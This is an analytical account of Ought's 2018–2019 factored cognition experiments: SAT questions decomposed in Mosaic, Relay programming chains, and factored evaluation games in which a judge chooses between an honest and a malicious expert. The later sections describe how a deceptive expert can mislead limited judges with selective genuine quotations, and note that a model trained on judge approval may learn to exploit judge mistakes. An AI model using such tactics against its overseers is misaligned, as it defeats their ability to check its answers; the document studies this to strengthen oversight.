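At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, a worker with 90 seconds can read 375 words, more than half of a 600-word passage. They can pick up much of the big picture but have no time left to think about it. A worker limited to 400 characters sees only about 65 words, which take about 16 seconds to read, and can then think about them for as long as they like. The character limit therefore comes closer to testing whether people can do useful work on a problem when they know very little of it, which is what Ought cared about.

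The character limit is also severe. The *Silas Marner* question and its four answers, in their full exam wording, total about 620 characters, too many for one workspace. The question fits with any two of the answers, so a group could compare the answers in pairs, but with A and C only nine characters would remain for evidence. A 600-word passage has about 3,600 characters, so reading it once would take at least nine workspaces, even if the questions took up no room.

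Removing the time limit weakens the safety argument. Stuhlmüller argued for short, isolated contributions partly on the grounds that they leave no room for hidden thinking, but someone with unlimited time can reason at length without writing any of it down. The small amount of material limits how far such reasoning can go, but less strictly than a time limit does.

Ought had little evidence for the change. Only the last session ran without time limits, and Ought reported no comparison between it and the others. The preference was based mostly on how the timed sessions had felt to participants. Ought kept to it, though, and limited its judges by characters in the 2019 experiments.

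### Few finished questions

The groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought gave no exact count, and attributed this to the extra work that decomposition creates. Questions that take a single person 5–10 minutes took "at least 1-2 hours with factored cognition", but the sessions lasted one hour. Ought thought the groups could have solved many or all of the questions with more time.

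Ought did not specify whether the 1–2 hours are elapsed time or the combined working time of everyone involved, and the difference is large. The table below, calculated from Ought's figures, pairs a five-minute question with one hour and a ten-minute question with two hours, and assumes seven to ten participants.

| Meaning of "1–2 hours" | Work per question | Multiple of one person's time |
|---|---|---|
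| Combined working time | 1–2 hours | 12 |
| Clock time, group spread over five questions | 1.4–4 hours | 17–24 |
| Clock time, whole group on one question | 7–20 hours | 84–120 |

All of these are minimums, because Ought wrote "at least". Its remark about the one-hour sessions suggests it meant clock time, and Mosaic's scheduler spread participants across the root questions, so the middle row may be closest. But combined working time fits the second session just as well. The seven to ten participants had at most ten combined hours for five questions, or two hours per question before subtracting any time for discussion, so they could have run short under that interpretation too.

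Some of the overhead comes from the tree structure itself. Vaniver (2019), writing on the forum LessWrong about factored cognition in general, argued that a tree leads to a lot of duplicated effort because its branches cannot communicate. Someone designing a car might work on each part separately and then change the parts after learning what the others require. In the *Silas Marner* tree, a worker checking answer B might find the sentence that proves answer A but cannot tell the person looking for it. Vaniver also pointed out that writing down everything a later worker needs takes more effort as the problem grows.

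The overhead limited what experiments with people could do in practice. Ten volunteers meeting for an hour could barely finish a handful of ten-minute questions, and the questions Ought ultimately cared about were far larger.

### Oracles

Ought therefore stopped making people work through the parts of a tree that it already expected to succeed. It added oracles to Mosaic. These participants have full background information and no budget limit, and they directly answer the subquestions that would give the least evidence about whether decomposition works. The other participants work on the rest.

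In the *Silas Marner* example, an oracle who has read the passage could immediately answer the subquestions about A, B and D. The group would then work only on C, where the evidence may be in two places. This would reduce the number of workspaces from 29 to 8 and the working time from about 44 minutes to 12.

Using oracles to skip branches makes the result weaker evidence. If the group finds the right answer, that shows the tree works, provided that the skipped branches would also have worked. Someone has to judge in advance which branches are safe to skip, and a branch that looks routine may not be. Oracles also remove the ordinary mistakes that add up in a large tree, so the experiment would not reveal their effect.

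An oracle might also give away too much. Oracles have read the passage and know the exam question, so they can easily say a little more than the subquestion requires and pass on understanding that the other workers are supposed to lack. The organizer could ask them to answer only the literal question, but people find this hard when they can see that a colleague is on the wrong track.

Ought described oracles as a response to what it had learned in the seven sessions, but gave no results from sessions that used them. They did influence its next step. *What we do and why* (2019) explains that a few experiments had convinced Ought that generating answers to any interesting task by decomposition takes extremely large trees. Oracles could replace whole subtrees, letting the group concentrate on the hardest ones. An adversary who wins by finding a case where decomposition fails could choose those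 subtrees. This deals with the problem of judging in advance which branches are safe to skip, and Ought realised that it was already close to the 2019 experiments, in which a malicious expert tries to mislead a judge.

### Teams, rules and norms

Ought learned as much about organising the participants as about the questions. After its internal trials, it had already decided to keep roughly the same people from week to week so that they could get better at decomposing questions and improve their strategies together. Experienced participants still fit the idea of workers who do not know the whole, because that idea concerns the particular question. Someone can be very experienced at writing clear subquestions and know nothing about the passage in front of them. IDA also needs people who decompose well. Results from a practised team do not show what newcomers could do.

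Ought also stopped relying on participants to limit themselves. In the early internal trials, it had asked them to show restraint, for instance by not using all the available time or not opening too many pointers. Under a new rule called "no holds barred", participants could do anything the software allowed to answer the root question. This made taking part simpler and successes easier to interpret, since the result no longer depended on how conscientiously each person held back.

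The rule also makes it important to set the right limits in the software. Under a time limit alone, a worker could paste the entire exam question into every subquestion, and all the workers below would then know what the group was trying to find out. A character limit makes this much harder, which is another reason to prefer it.

Ought also found that participants needed shared norms, such as whether a worker with a minute left and no good use for it should keep trying or return the time to the person who asked. Either norm can work if everyone follows it, but when habits differ, the asker cannot tell whether a quick, short reply means that the question was easy or that the worker gave up. Participants collected proposed norms and strategies in a shared document over several sessions, but by the end of the year they still did not consistently agree on the norms or follow them.

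The same participants also suggested nearly all the improvements that Miller made to the Mosaic app in this period, along with many more that Ought had not yet implemented.

### Stuhlmüller's verdict

Stuhlmüller hesitated to draw conclusions about factored cognition itself, saying only that it seemed neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard. He was confident that participants could learn to solve SAT reading questions reliably with more practice and more time per question, but added that even this had taken practice on one specific kind of problem.

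The sessions barely support even this cautious verdict. They had no control group, and Ought did not report how the same people did on the same questions when working alone, or when working together with the passage in front of them. Nobody can tell, then, how much of the difficulty came from isolation and how much from the time limit or the new software. Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes a plan for a small version of such a comparison, the five-person test of true isolation, but its account of the seven sessions does not include a result from one.

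The number of correct answers would also have been weak evidence, because a group guessing at random on five four-option questions would get at least one right about 76% of the time. Ought would have needed many more finished questions to measure accuracy. It was also changing the rules and software as it went, so the seven sessions were not repetitions of the same experiment.

The participants were also close to a best case. They worked at organisations with an interest in AI safety, and Stuhlmüller later confirmed that they knew the research background, including what amplification is and what problem it should solve. He defended the choice by saying that it is easy to do "busywork that doesn't tell you anything about the question of interest", and he thought that scaling up any earlier would have been a mistake. This is a reasonable way to develop a method, but the sessions provide little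 evidence about how well it would work with people who lack this background or do not particularly want it to succeed.

Like the examples in Stuhlmüller's talk, SAT questions probably don't show the hardest part of factored cognition, which is building up new concepts, because their subquestions deal directly with the problem at hand, such as what a paragraph contains. Ought planned to try questions from more domains and to add participants slowly. Three months later it switched to judging answers, and its next progress update reported no further sessions on SAT questions, so Stuhlmüller's prediction that the group could learn to solve them reliably remained untested.

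## Programming in ten-minute turns

While one group of volunteers answered exam questions through trees in Mosaic, another worked on programming puzzles without a tree. From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran an experiment called Relay, in which programmers took ten-minute turns on the same problem. Each player received the notes and code that earlier players had left, tried to make progress, and then handed the problem to someone who had not seen it before. Ought wanted to see which strategies people would come up with when the software didn't force them to ask subquestions.

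In 2017, Buck Shlegeris, a programmer who had been reading Christiano's essays on capability amplification, proposed turning them into a game. The first player receives a hard programming problem by email and has ten minutes to write the email that the second player will receive. Shlegeris suggested keeping a list of tasks at the top of the email. A player who thought of three approaches could leave a task to investigate each one, and a fourth task for a later player to read the three summaries and pursue the most promising approach.

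Shlegeris expected the difficulty of working this way to depend heavily on the task. He guessed that he could build the visible part of a web app using ten-minute turns in less than twice the usual time, because the steps come in an obvious order. He doubted that any number of ten-minute turns would produce a good translation of a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French. Ten-second turns seemed impossible to him, and two-week turns much easier than ten-minute ones.

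A simple formula, which is not Ought's, shows why. If a turn lasts *t* minutes and a new player needs *c* minutes to catch up, only *t* − *c* minutes go into new work, so the group takes *t*/(*t* − *c*) times as long as one person who never has to catch up. With ten-minute turns, five minutes of catching up doubles the total time, and eight minutes multiplies it by five. If catching up takes all ten minutes, the group makes no progress, however many players join. With hour-long turns, ten minutes of catching up would add only 20%.

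### A chain instead of a tree

Goldhaber took the problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people usually solve by writing a short program. One of the simpler problems is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Players need some mathematical insight and a working program, and the website can check their answer. Each group shared a Google document for notes and a code editor in the browser. A relay ended when a player computed the correct answer.

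Relay is the iterative scheme from Ought's taxonomy. Every player could read the problem, all the notes and all the code, whereas Mosaic hid the root question from most workers. Only the time limit kept Relay players from understanding everything. On an easy problem, a player might understand it all in a few minutes, and Relay then tested little more than how well people hand over work. On a hard problem, players had no time to both understand the whole and contribute, so they depended on earlier players to define a piece they could work on. Relay came close to factored cognition only in this second case.

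As a tree grows, each worker still sees one question and a few answers, and many people can work on separate branches at once. In a chain, the notes and code pile up in one place, and every new player has the same ten minutes to deal with them. Unless players keep tidying up, *c* in the formula above rises until nobody can contribute.

### Four solved problems out of forty

Ought (2018) published its count in December, shortly after the experiment ended. Goldhaber and Owain Evans gave slightly different figures when they wrote up the experiment in July 2020.

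| | December 2018 | July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98 sign-ups | 103 volunteers |
| Problems started | 40 | 40 |
| Ten-minute attempts | 281 | – |
| Total working time | about 47 hours | 48 hours |
| Problems with longer chains | 25 with at least five attempts | 25 with more than five people |
| Problems solved | 4 | 4 |

The differences are too small to affect any conclusion. The working time almost exactly equals 281 ten-minute turns (46.8 hours), which suggests that Ought counted every turn at its full length.

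Players solved only four of the forty problems, but they may have had too little time. On average each problem received seven turns, or about 70 minutes. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players would need 20–90 minutes to solve such a problem alone, and they expected Relay to be substantially slower. If it took only twice as long, the problems would need between 40 minutes and three hours, and seven turns would be enough only for those that one person could solve in 35 minutes or less.

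The players also spread their effort unevenly. Fifteen problems received at most four turns, or 40 minutes. One problem took 41 turns, about 15% of all the work in the experiment, and without it the average for the others falls to about 62 minutes. A relay had no point at which it officially failed and stayed unsolved when people stopped joining it, so most of the unsolved problems are better described as unfinished.

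The number of solved problems is therefore a poor guide to how many the groups could have solved with more turns. For the same reason, the time spent on an unsolved problem is only a lower bound on the time Relay would need, so it isn't directly comparable to the time a person needs alone. The individual chains are more informative because they show what happened as players handed the work on.

### Three chains

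The Prize Strings problem went well. The Algorithms, a public collection of example code, reproduces a version in which a school gives a prize for good attendance. A child loses the prize by being absent three days in a row or late more than once. Each day is marked O for on time, A for absent or L for late, so there are 81 possible records for four days, and 43 of them earn a prize. The task is to count the prize-earning records for 30 days.

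The players needed only three turns and quickly built on each other's work. The problem suits short turns because a program can count the records day by day without storing them. It only has to track whether the child has already been late and how many absences in a row the record ends with, which gives six cases. A new player can understand this in a couple of minutes. A player who doubts the code can also run it for four days and check that the result is 43.

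The group made 13 attempts at Project Euler's *A Scoop of Blancmange* (2009), which asks for the area under the blancmange curve that lies inside a certain circle, rounded to eight decimal places. The blancmange curve is a jagged curve made by adding up an infinite series of smaller and smaller zigzags. The group's answer was off by one in the last decimal place, so the problem counts as unsolved under the rules, although the method was very probably right.

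The person who wrote the program can easily fix an error this small, but a newcomer will find it hard to trace. A program has to cut off the infinite series somewhere. If it stops after 20 zigzags, the height of the curve can be off by up to about a millionth, and after 30 by up to about a billionth. Slicing the area into strips and finding where the curve crosses the circle each add a little more error. The website shows only that an answer is wrong, so somebody starting a new turn could not know whether to add more zigzags or look for a mistake in the method. In some turns of the chain, apparently nobody changed anything.

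Pandigital Step Numbers had the longest chain, with 41 players. Project Euler's *Step Numbers* defines a step number as one whose neighbouring digits differ by one, such as 45656. A pandigital number contains every digit from 0 to 9 at least once. The task is to count the numbers below 10⁴⁰ that are both. There are too many to list, so a program has to build them up digit by digit, and the group's code used ten true-or-false values to record which digits a number had already used.

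One line of the code wrongly set the mark for a number's first digit to "false", as if the number did not contain that digit. The mistake stayed in the code until the last player, and Goldhaber and Evans thought it probably contributed to the group's failure. The players had otherwise made substantial progress. Their 41 turns add up to nearly seven hours, more than four times the longest estimate for a person working alone.

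Small cases show the effect of the line, assuming the rest of the program was correct. The only ten-digit pandigital step number is 9876543210. The faulty program would miss it, because it doesn't mark the leading 9, which never appears again. There are three with eleven digits: 10123456789, 89876543210 and 98765432101. The program would count the first two, because their first digits appear again later, and miss the third. It would therefore find only two of the four numbers below 10¹¹. For the full problem, it would print a very large number that looks as plausible as the correct one.

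This test takes a few minutes on paper and helps locate the faulty line, since both missing numbers begin with a digit that doesn't appear again. But Project Euler gives a count for a smaller limit with Prize Strings but not with this problem, so a player would have had to think of the test and work out the answers by hand. Someone who had just spent most of their turn reading code had little time for that.

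The bug also shows why many short inspections are not equivalent to a long one. If 30 people worked on the code after the mistake was introduced, and each had an independent one-in-ten chance of noticing it, the chance that all of them would miss it would be about 4%. But the players' chances were not independent, because each began with the same notes and the same code and ran out of time at about the same point. To find the bug, a player had to know what the marks meant and follow the code closely enough to see that one was wrong. Anything a player had understood by the end of a turn was lost unless they wrote it down.

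Each player also had to choose between trusting the existing code and checking it. Checking could use up the whole turn and leave the next player with the same choice. Trusting the code allowed progress, but the new work would build on any mistakes already there. Ought noted that the choice was harder among strangers, because players could not rule out that earlier players had introduced bugs, and some had.

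A tree would not automatically stop mistakes from spreading as they do through shared code, because participants can pass an answer upwards as a pointer without opening it. But a tree makes it easier to ask two people the same subquestion separately and compare their answers. In Relay, everyone inherited a single copy of the program, so anyone giving a second opinion usually started from the first person's code.

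### Ten pages of notes

One player later described what a turn was like. Sometimes the problem was simple enough to understand quickly, and the player could follow the solution so far. At other times the player opened a ten-page document that recorded everything people had tried, with no clear next step. In a few cases, reading the problem and the notes took the full ten minutes, leaving no time even to restate the problem more simply for the next person.

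The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a specific task. For example, one problem needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime, and the player could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem. Such tasks were not always available. The player gave finding a bug as an example of work that often requires understanding both the problem and the program.

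The players developed several habits to reduce the reading. They began labelling their notes, for instance with square brackets or by striking out text, so that the next person could see which parts to read and which to skip. On a problem called Prime Triples Geometric Sequence, the document had become so messy that some players spent their turns cleaning it up and writing clear next steps. Ought listed the following as strategies that seemed helpful:

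- Players spent part of the turn preparing the next person's turn, by organising the notes and restating the problem in simpler terms.
- They wrote tests for parts of the solution.
- They kept a list of tasks and marked which were ready to do and which somebody still had to make more concrete.

The task list is close to what Shlegeris had proposed before anyone played. These habits also made the chain more like a tree, because a self-contained task with a clear result is nearly a subquestion. Writing such a task for a stranger takes much the same skill that participants practised in Mosaic. After watching the players, Goldhaber similarly concluded that people planning a decomposition should first decide what each part will return, because this simplifies the work on that part and makes the parts easier to combine. He also wanted software that lets a player hide details from the next player.

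In Relay, players still had to look at the whole state of the work and decide what to do next, a job that Mosaic's recursive structure divides up. In a long chain, this was the part that no longer fitted into ten minutes. Ought did not think it had learned anything substantial about which alternative strategies were most promising. It had not compared groups that used these habits with groups that did not, so the only evidence that the habits helped is the impressions of players and organisers.

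### Who played, and what Ought could conclude

Relay had more participants than Mosaic, but fewer of them returned. Ought observed that participants usually needed several attempts to understand that doing well meant making a small contribution and leaving the next person in a better position. Participants averaged fewer than three turns each. Because a small group did much of the work, the typical volunteer took even fewer turns and probably stopped before learning this.

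The players also differed widely in skill, and some could not have solved the problems on their own. When a relay of such players failed, Ought could not tell whether splitting up the work was to blame. This was less of a problem in the SAT sessions. It would have helped to have similar programmers solve the same problems without interruption, but Ought did not run that comparison. Without a rigorous comparison, Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that Relay with inexperienced players is "probably" less efficient than ordinary work on these problems.

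By December 2018 Ought had begun relays with small, fixed teams, hoping to give players more practice and more reason to trust each other's code. It had also added a chat for discussing strategy and a page where people could follow problems they had worked on. The teams were a sensible response to these difficulties, but Ought reported no results from them in its next update, in October 2019.

Goldhaber drew few conclusions from Relay about whether decomposition works, although critics have used it as evidence against the approach. He said in 2020 that Ought had hoped to learn how difficult this kind of collaboration is, and that easy successes might have led to competitions between teams to develop the best strategies. The groups found the problems hard, but he could not say whether the cause was the choice of problems, the make-up of the teams or the software. He and Evans also thought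 Relay would matter less if factored cognition turned out to depend on independent subquestions, since Relay had never required them.

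## Judging an honest and a malicious expert: the 2019 experiments

In both Mosaic and Relay, participants had to produce the answers themselves and usually ran out of time before they could. In March 2019, Ought began asking participants to judge answers instead. Two people who had read a text each proposed an answer to a question about it, and one of them was trying to deceive. Participants who had not read the text had to decide which answer to believe. Ought ran these factored evaluation experiments until the end of 2019, with many more hours of work than in 2018.

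### Why Ought stopped asking for answers

Ought gave four reasons for the change in its October 2019 update, and some of them hold up better than others.

Ought argued that if experts can already answer a question, people should use those answers instead of rebuilding them from small pieces. Ought particularly wanted to use machine learning systems trained end to end, meaning trained directly on final results with no readable steps in between, as long as somebody could evaluate their output. This saves a great deal of work, but it gives up part of what Stuhlmüller had wanted in 2018, which was to supervise a system's reasoning as well as its results. Because an end-to-end system's reasoning is hidden, people can check the system only by evaluating its answers. Developers also have to automate two jobs, producing answers and judging them.

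Ought argued that checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and gave Sudoku as an example. Twenty-seven workers can confirm that a finished grid obeys the rules, with each looking at only one row, column or box. Open-ended questions have no such rules. In a June 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller gave the example of someone deciding whether to have laser eye surgery. One expert advises against it because the risk of complications outweighs the benefits. Another recommends it because it pays for itself over ten years. A person who knows little about the subject can't tell which answer is better, and can't follow everything the experts know. Checking is easier here only if people can break it into smaller parts, and Ought was trying to find out whether they can.

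The size of the trees was another reason for the new design, and the oracles in Mosaic had already brought Ought most of the way to it. If oracles answer most of a tree and an adversary chooses the branch left for the participants, the oracles do almost the same job as an honest expert and the adversary almost the same job as a malicious one. If the adversary also proposes a wrong answer and the group has to choose between it and the oracle's, the experiment is factored evaluation. Most of the reduction in work comes from exploring a single branch. Ought found within months that trees get too large in factored evaluation as well.

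Ought's remaining argument was about training. A demonstration shows a model one good answer. If the model can't reproduce it exactly, developers need to measure which of its imperfect attempts is closest, and similar wording is a poor guide. "The surgery is worth the risk" and "The surgery is not worth the risk" differ by one word, while two good answers may have hardly any words in common. Developers can instead use a judge's choice between two answers as a reward in reinforcement learning. This is probably the strongest of the four arguments, because nobody expected a model to copy a large tree of workers perfectly. However, a model rewarded for a judge's approval may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Having a person play the malicious expert is a way to look for those mistakes early.

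Ought did not abandon generation for good. It expected that deployed systems would use both kinds of decomposition, or something that combined their advantages.

### The rules of the game

In one of Ought's examples, the root question is what a reviewer for Pitchfork, an online music magazine, thinks of an album. The judge may read at most 650 characters, or about 108 words, so they can never read the whole review. To illustrate the limit, Ought summarised its own October update in six points that fit within it.

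Both experts can read the whole text. Stuhlmüller explained that Ought told one of them to be as accurate and honest as possible. It told the other to trick the judge with an answer that seems plausible but that anyone who had read the article would clearly see was wrong. The game then runs as follows:

1. A judge receives a question and two answers, without knowing which expert wrote which.
2. If the judge can tell which answer is honest, they select it, and the game for that question ends.
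3. Otherwise the judge asks a subquestion, and both experts answer it. A different judge receives the subquestion with its two answers and plays the same game from step 1.
4. The answer selected by the second judge goes back to the first judge, who returns to step 2.
5. A judge may ask at most six questions and then has to decide.

Nobody may misquote the text or lie about where a quotation comes from. Without this rule, a malicious expert could invent evidence, and further questions would only produce more invented evidence. A malicious expert can still choose genuine quotations that give the wrong impression.

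Ought rewarded the malicious expert for fooling the judge. At the time of the talk it did not yet reward the honest expert, and Stuhlmüller said it relied on participants "just doing the right thing". Ought planned to reward honest experts in the long term, because in the intended application experts care only about their score. The honest experts in the experiment therefore had different motives from those in the proposal. An honest participant who wants to help the judge will probably put more effort into a clear answer than one who only wants to be paid, but a participant with nothing to win may put in less.

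Ought also gave the malicious expert other advantages, for a reason Rohin Shah explained in the Alignment Newsletter when he summarised the October update. To show that judges reliably pick the honest answer, Ought would have to cover every possible strategy for deceiving them, and a human participant may not find the best one. The advantages were meant to make up for this by imitating a more capable opponent. This is a reasonable substitute, but no one can say how capable an opponent a given set of advantages represents.

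### Could an aircraft carrier be made of ice?

Stuhlmüller demonstrated the method with Project Habakkuk, a British plan from the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from pykrete, a mixture of ice and wood pulp. The experts read a long Wikipedia article about the plan, but the judges did not. Three of the questions in the tree appear below, slightly shortened. He did not say which expert gave which answer, but the "honest" and "malicious" labels follow from his remark that it was a terrible plan.

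| Judge | Question | Honest answer | Malicious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | According to the article, could Project Habakkuk have worked? | No, the approach had fundamental problems | Yes, if military commanders had not opposed it |
| Second | How strong is the argument that *MythBusters* proved a pykrete boat is possible? | Some claims refute it | It is a strong argument |
| Third | Is it true that the *MythBusters* team didn't think it would work at scale? | A quotation that they built a small boat but doubted an aircraft carrier was possible | A quotation that they found pykrete to be bulletproof |

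The root judge has never heard of the project and finds both answers plausible. They ask for the best argument that the plan could have worked, and learn that the television programme *MythBusters* built a boat out of pykrete. They then ask how strong that argument is, and this question goes to the second judge.

The second judge can't assess the argument directly either, because they don't know how good the refuting claims are. They can ask whether a particular claim would refute the argument if it were true, and whether it is true. The third judge answers the second question. One quotation mentions doubts about a full-sized ship and the other is about bullets, so the third judge can choose at once without knowing what Habakkuk was or why anybody is asking.

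The results then go back up. The second judge learns that the team had doubts about building at scale and that such doubts would refute the argument, so they select "Some claims refute it". The root judge learns that the best argument for the plan fails and chooses the answer that the plan had fundamental problems.

The last step can fail because rejecting one argument for a conclusion does not show that the conclusion is false, unless that argument was the best one available. A malicious expert has a reason to choose an argument that judges will find hard to refute, which may not be the one with the best evidence. A careful root judge would also use some of their remaining questions to ask what the fundamental problems were.

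### Why the honest answer should win

An argument by induction is meant to show why the game works. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work*, the written version of Stuhlmüller's talk, contains the idea.

Some questions are simple enough for a judge to recognise the honest answer directly, as the third judge did. If the honest answer wins whenever a question needs at most *d* levels of subquestions, it also wins when a question needs *d* + 1. Each subquestion then needs at most *d* levels, so the judge receives honest answers to all of them. With honest answers to the right subquestions, the judge can recognise the honest answer to the original question. By induction, the honest answer wins for trees of any depth.

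If wrong answers always lose, even an expert who only wants a high score does best by answering honestly. Good incentives for small questions lead step by step to good incentives for large ones. For the eye surgery decision, a judge could read ten Reddit posts and reward the better summary of the factors the posts mention. Good answers about posts and clinical trials would help the judge choose between two lists of relevant factors, and a good list would help with the decision itself.

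The conclusion depends on several assumptions, and each has to hold at every question in the tree:

- At most six subquestions are enough to settle the question, and everything the judge needs to read fits into 650 characters.
- The judge thinks of those subquestions without having read the text.
- Each subquestion is closer than its parent to something a judge can check, or the tree never ends.
- The honest expert knows the right answer and can make it more convincing than a plausible wrong one.
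- The judge draws the right conclusion from the honest answers.

An album review can easily violate the third assumption. Suppose a reviewer praises three songs but finds the album dull. The malicious expert claims that the reviewer liked it and quotes the praise, while the honest expert quotes a complaint. Both quotations are genuine. The judge would naturally ask next which one better represents the reviewer's overall opinion, but that is nearly the root question again. Someone who has read the review can answer it immediately from its general tone, which no single quotation conveys. A better judge might ask about the final paragraph, or whether the complaint is about one song or the whole album, but they would have to think of these questions with very little information.

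The induction also assumes that no judge makes a mistake. If the third judge in the Habakkuk example had carelessly picked the quotation about bullets, the second judge would have concluded that nobody doubted the plan at scale and reasonably called the *MythBusters* argument strong. The root judge would then have reasonably chosen the malicious answer, that the carrier could have worked, and could not have seen the third judge's mistake from their own workspace.

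### Six questions per judge

If every judge uses all six questions, a tree with *d* levels below the root contains (6ᵈ⁺¹ − 1)/5 questions. The table gives these totals, along with the chance that no judge errs if each is right 99% of the time and their mistakes are independent. Both are calculated from the six-question limit, and Ought did not report them.

| Levels below the root | Questions at the lowest level | Questions in the whole tree | Chance of no mistake |
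|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 99% |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 93% |
| 2 | 36 | 43 | 65% |
| 3 | 216 | 259 | 7% |

Like the earlier estimate for a tree of 101 workers, the last column is pessimistic because it ignores the chance that somebody catches a mistake. But it is optimistic in treating mistakes as random, because a malicious expert looks for questions on which a judge is likely to make one. The expert can write a misleading answer at every point in the tree and needs only one of the important ones to succeed.

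In an extreme case of how large these trees can get, Ought reported one that ran for more than two months without reaching an answer at the root. By then it had 42 subquestions, and 22 participants had worked on 195 assignments. Including the root, it had 43 questions, as many as a full tree with two levels, although Ought did not describe its shape.

The 195 assignments average about 4.5 per question. Every question needs an answer from each expert and a decision from a judge, and a judge who asks subquestions has to return to the workspace when the replies arrive. At the same rate, a full three-level tree would take about 1,170 assignments.

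The participants completed at most about three assignments a day in this tree. Waiting probably caused much of the delay, since a shortage of labour doesn't fit well with the hours Ought's participants were working by October. A judge can't choose a good second question until the first answer arrives, and that answer may depend on another judge who is also waiting for an answer. People also took their turns whenever it suited them, so a chain of these steps could take days even if each one took minutes.

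By the same figures, each participant completed nearly nine assignments in this tree on average, so the judges may not have been fully isolated. The experts know the whole text anyway, but a judge who handled several questions in the same tree would have learned more about it than 650 characters can convey.

### Exploring one branch

Ought responded with a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch. The honest and the malicious expert explore only one path down the tree, which they agree on, and accept each other's answers everywhere else. A tree with three levels then needs judges for four questions instead of 259. If each judge is right 99% of the time, the chance that all four are right is about 96%.

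The idea resembles AI safety via debate, a 2018 proposal in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge and follow a single line of disagreement. Shah listed this kind of reduction in work among the reasons to prefer evaluation, since two opposed experts can look for the point that matters, while a group producing an answer has no experts to find it for them.

Unlike the full game, the shortcut requires the experts to know where their disagreement lies and to predict how the rest of the tree would turn out if judges worked through it. An honest expert who picks a bad branch can lose a question they would have won in the full game.

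The outcome also depends on which expert has to yield. In the Habakkuk tree, the second judge needs to know both that the claim would refute the *MythBusters* argument and that the claim is true. If the malicious expert denies both and the group explores a single branch, the honest expert can defend only one point, despite being right on both. If they have to yield on the other, they lose the argument. The rule works only if the malicious expert has to pick one point to attack and accept the honest answer on the rest. A fair version of the game would need to settle in advance who yields, especially when the experts disagree about which branch to explore.

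Who chooses the branch also affects what a result means. If the malicious expert chooses the path most likely to fool the judges and the honest answer still wins, that is some evidence that it would have won on the other paths. If the honest expert chooses an easy path, a win is little evidence about the rest of the tree. Even the malicious expert may miss the path most likely to fool the judges, so a win on a path they chose is weaker evidence than a win in a complete tree would be. But complete trees were not finishing, and Ought needed finished trees to find out whether a strategy led to the right answer.

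### Sixty people looking for strategies

By October 2019, more than 60 participants were working a total of over 150 hours a week on the experiments, more than all the Mosaic and Relay sessions had taken together. Ought now paid contractors $25 an hour instead of relying on volunteers from AI safety organisations.

Ought had hoped that participants would develop good strategies on their own. It would set the rules and tell participants how they had done, and as more people tried to win, they would discover which questions a judge should ask in which situations. The norms of the Mosaic sessions and the task lists in Relay had developed this way to some extent. Ought published four of the strategies that came out of the 2019 experiments, and none was enough on its own.

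**Claim Validation**, by Erol Can Akbaba, splits each expert's answer into separate claims. The experts then give evidence for each claim and argue about whose evidence is better. This works well against an answer that contains a false statement, but less well against one that is true throughout and leaves out the important fact, like the reviewer's praise for three songs.

In **Malicious Credences**, by Liam Donovan, the judge asks the experts how probable it is that each answer is better and which parts of each answer are likely to mislead. The experts also have to provide the evidence that would help the judge most. The judge can't conclude much from the probabilities, because a malicious expert can state any number. The warnings are more useful, because each expert has to point out specific passages in the other's answer, so the judge knows where to look.

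Christiano and Saunders proposed **always asking the same question**: "What procedure should I use to decide which of the two answers is better?" The judge then follows the procedure. This is the most general of the four strategies because it isn't specific to album reviews, and it doesn't require the judge to have any ideas of their own. But the malicious expert will also propose a procedure, one that favours the wrong answer. A second judge has to choose between the two procedures, and under the same strategy would begin by asking for a procedure for comparing them. At some point a judge has to recognise a biased procedure without asking for another one.

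**Factored Justification**, by Saunders, and the similar **Factored Explanation**, by Mati Roy, require the experts to write a complete argument for each answer in a standard format before judging starts. Judges then check the two arguments and no longer have to invent questions, and the size of the tree is known from the beginning. Ought's film review study used complete written arguments in a similar way.

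Ought gave two explanations for why play had not produced better strategies. First, participants adapted to the game, so many of their strategies depended on its particular rules and on Pitchfork reviews. Always asking for the last paragraph, for example, may win games about reviews but does not help with questions about eye surgery. Second, Ought wanted strategies that might carry over to open-ended questions, but the game did not reward participants for finding them.

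Inventing strategies was also difficult, both for participants and for Ought's own staff. Ought concluded that a few people needed to work on it for long stretches, and that a background in probability and logic helped. When it recruited contractors earlier that year, it had expected skill with language to matter more than skill with mathematics or engineering. Both views may be right, since writing a clear answer and designing a strategy are different jobs, but the game had given both jobs to the same people.

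Ought's project was about dividing thought into small pieces, but it found that this problem required sustained attention from a few people. This does not refute factored cognition, because the judges only have to carry out a strategy in small steps, and someone can spend months designing it beforehand. The finding fits Stuhlmüller's view that coming up with the algorithm is the hard part.

### Votes and missing win rates

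Some malicious answers won because a participant misread a question or a passage. To keep such mistakes from deciding the result of a whole tree, Ought began looking into ensembling, where several people do the same task and vote.

Voting greatly reduces errors when judges make mistakes independently. If each judge is wrong 1% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 0.03% of the time. This raises the chance of getting through a 259-question tree without a mistake from 7% to about 93%, but takes three times as many judges. If each judge is wrong 10% of the time, a majority of three is wrong 2.8% of the time.

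But the game is designed to produce correlated mistakes. All three judges read the same misleading answer, and if it fools one it will probably fool the others. When a question is so deceptive that each judge is wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 65% of the time, so voting makes matters slightly worse. Ensembling can stop the malicious expert from winning by luck, which was Ought's stated aim, but overcoming deception depends on the quality of the strategies. In the later film review study, Ought (2020) found that judges disagreed widely about the same step even after seeing the same evidence, which is a further reason for caution.

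By its own account, Ought had not shown by October 2019 that the method was reliable. Neither its update nor Stuhlmüller's talk reports how often judges chose the honest answer, so people outside Ought cannot tell whether judges did better than chance. Ought also did not report how judges did when they saw only the two answers and could not ask questions, a comparison needed to show that the subquestions helped. Ought did publish accuracy figures for the film review study, but judges in that study rated the steps of a finished argument and did not ask questions, so the figures do not show how well judges did in this game.

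Playing enough games for a convincing win rate would have taken a long time in any case. Even 30 honest wins in 30 games would leave open, at the 95% confidence level, a failure rate as high as 9.5%. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% would take 299 wins in a row. One of Ought's trees had failed to finish in two months, and the rules were still changing. The win rate would also apply only to the malicious experts who took part, since a better one might win with the same judges.

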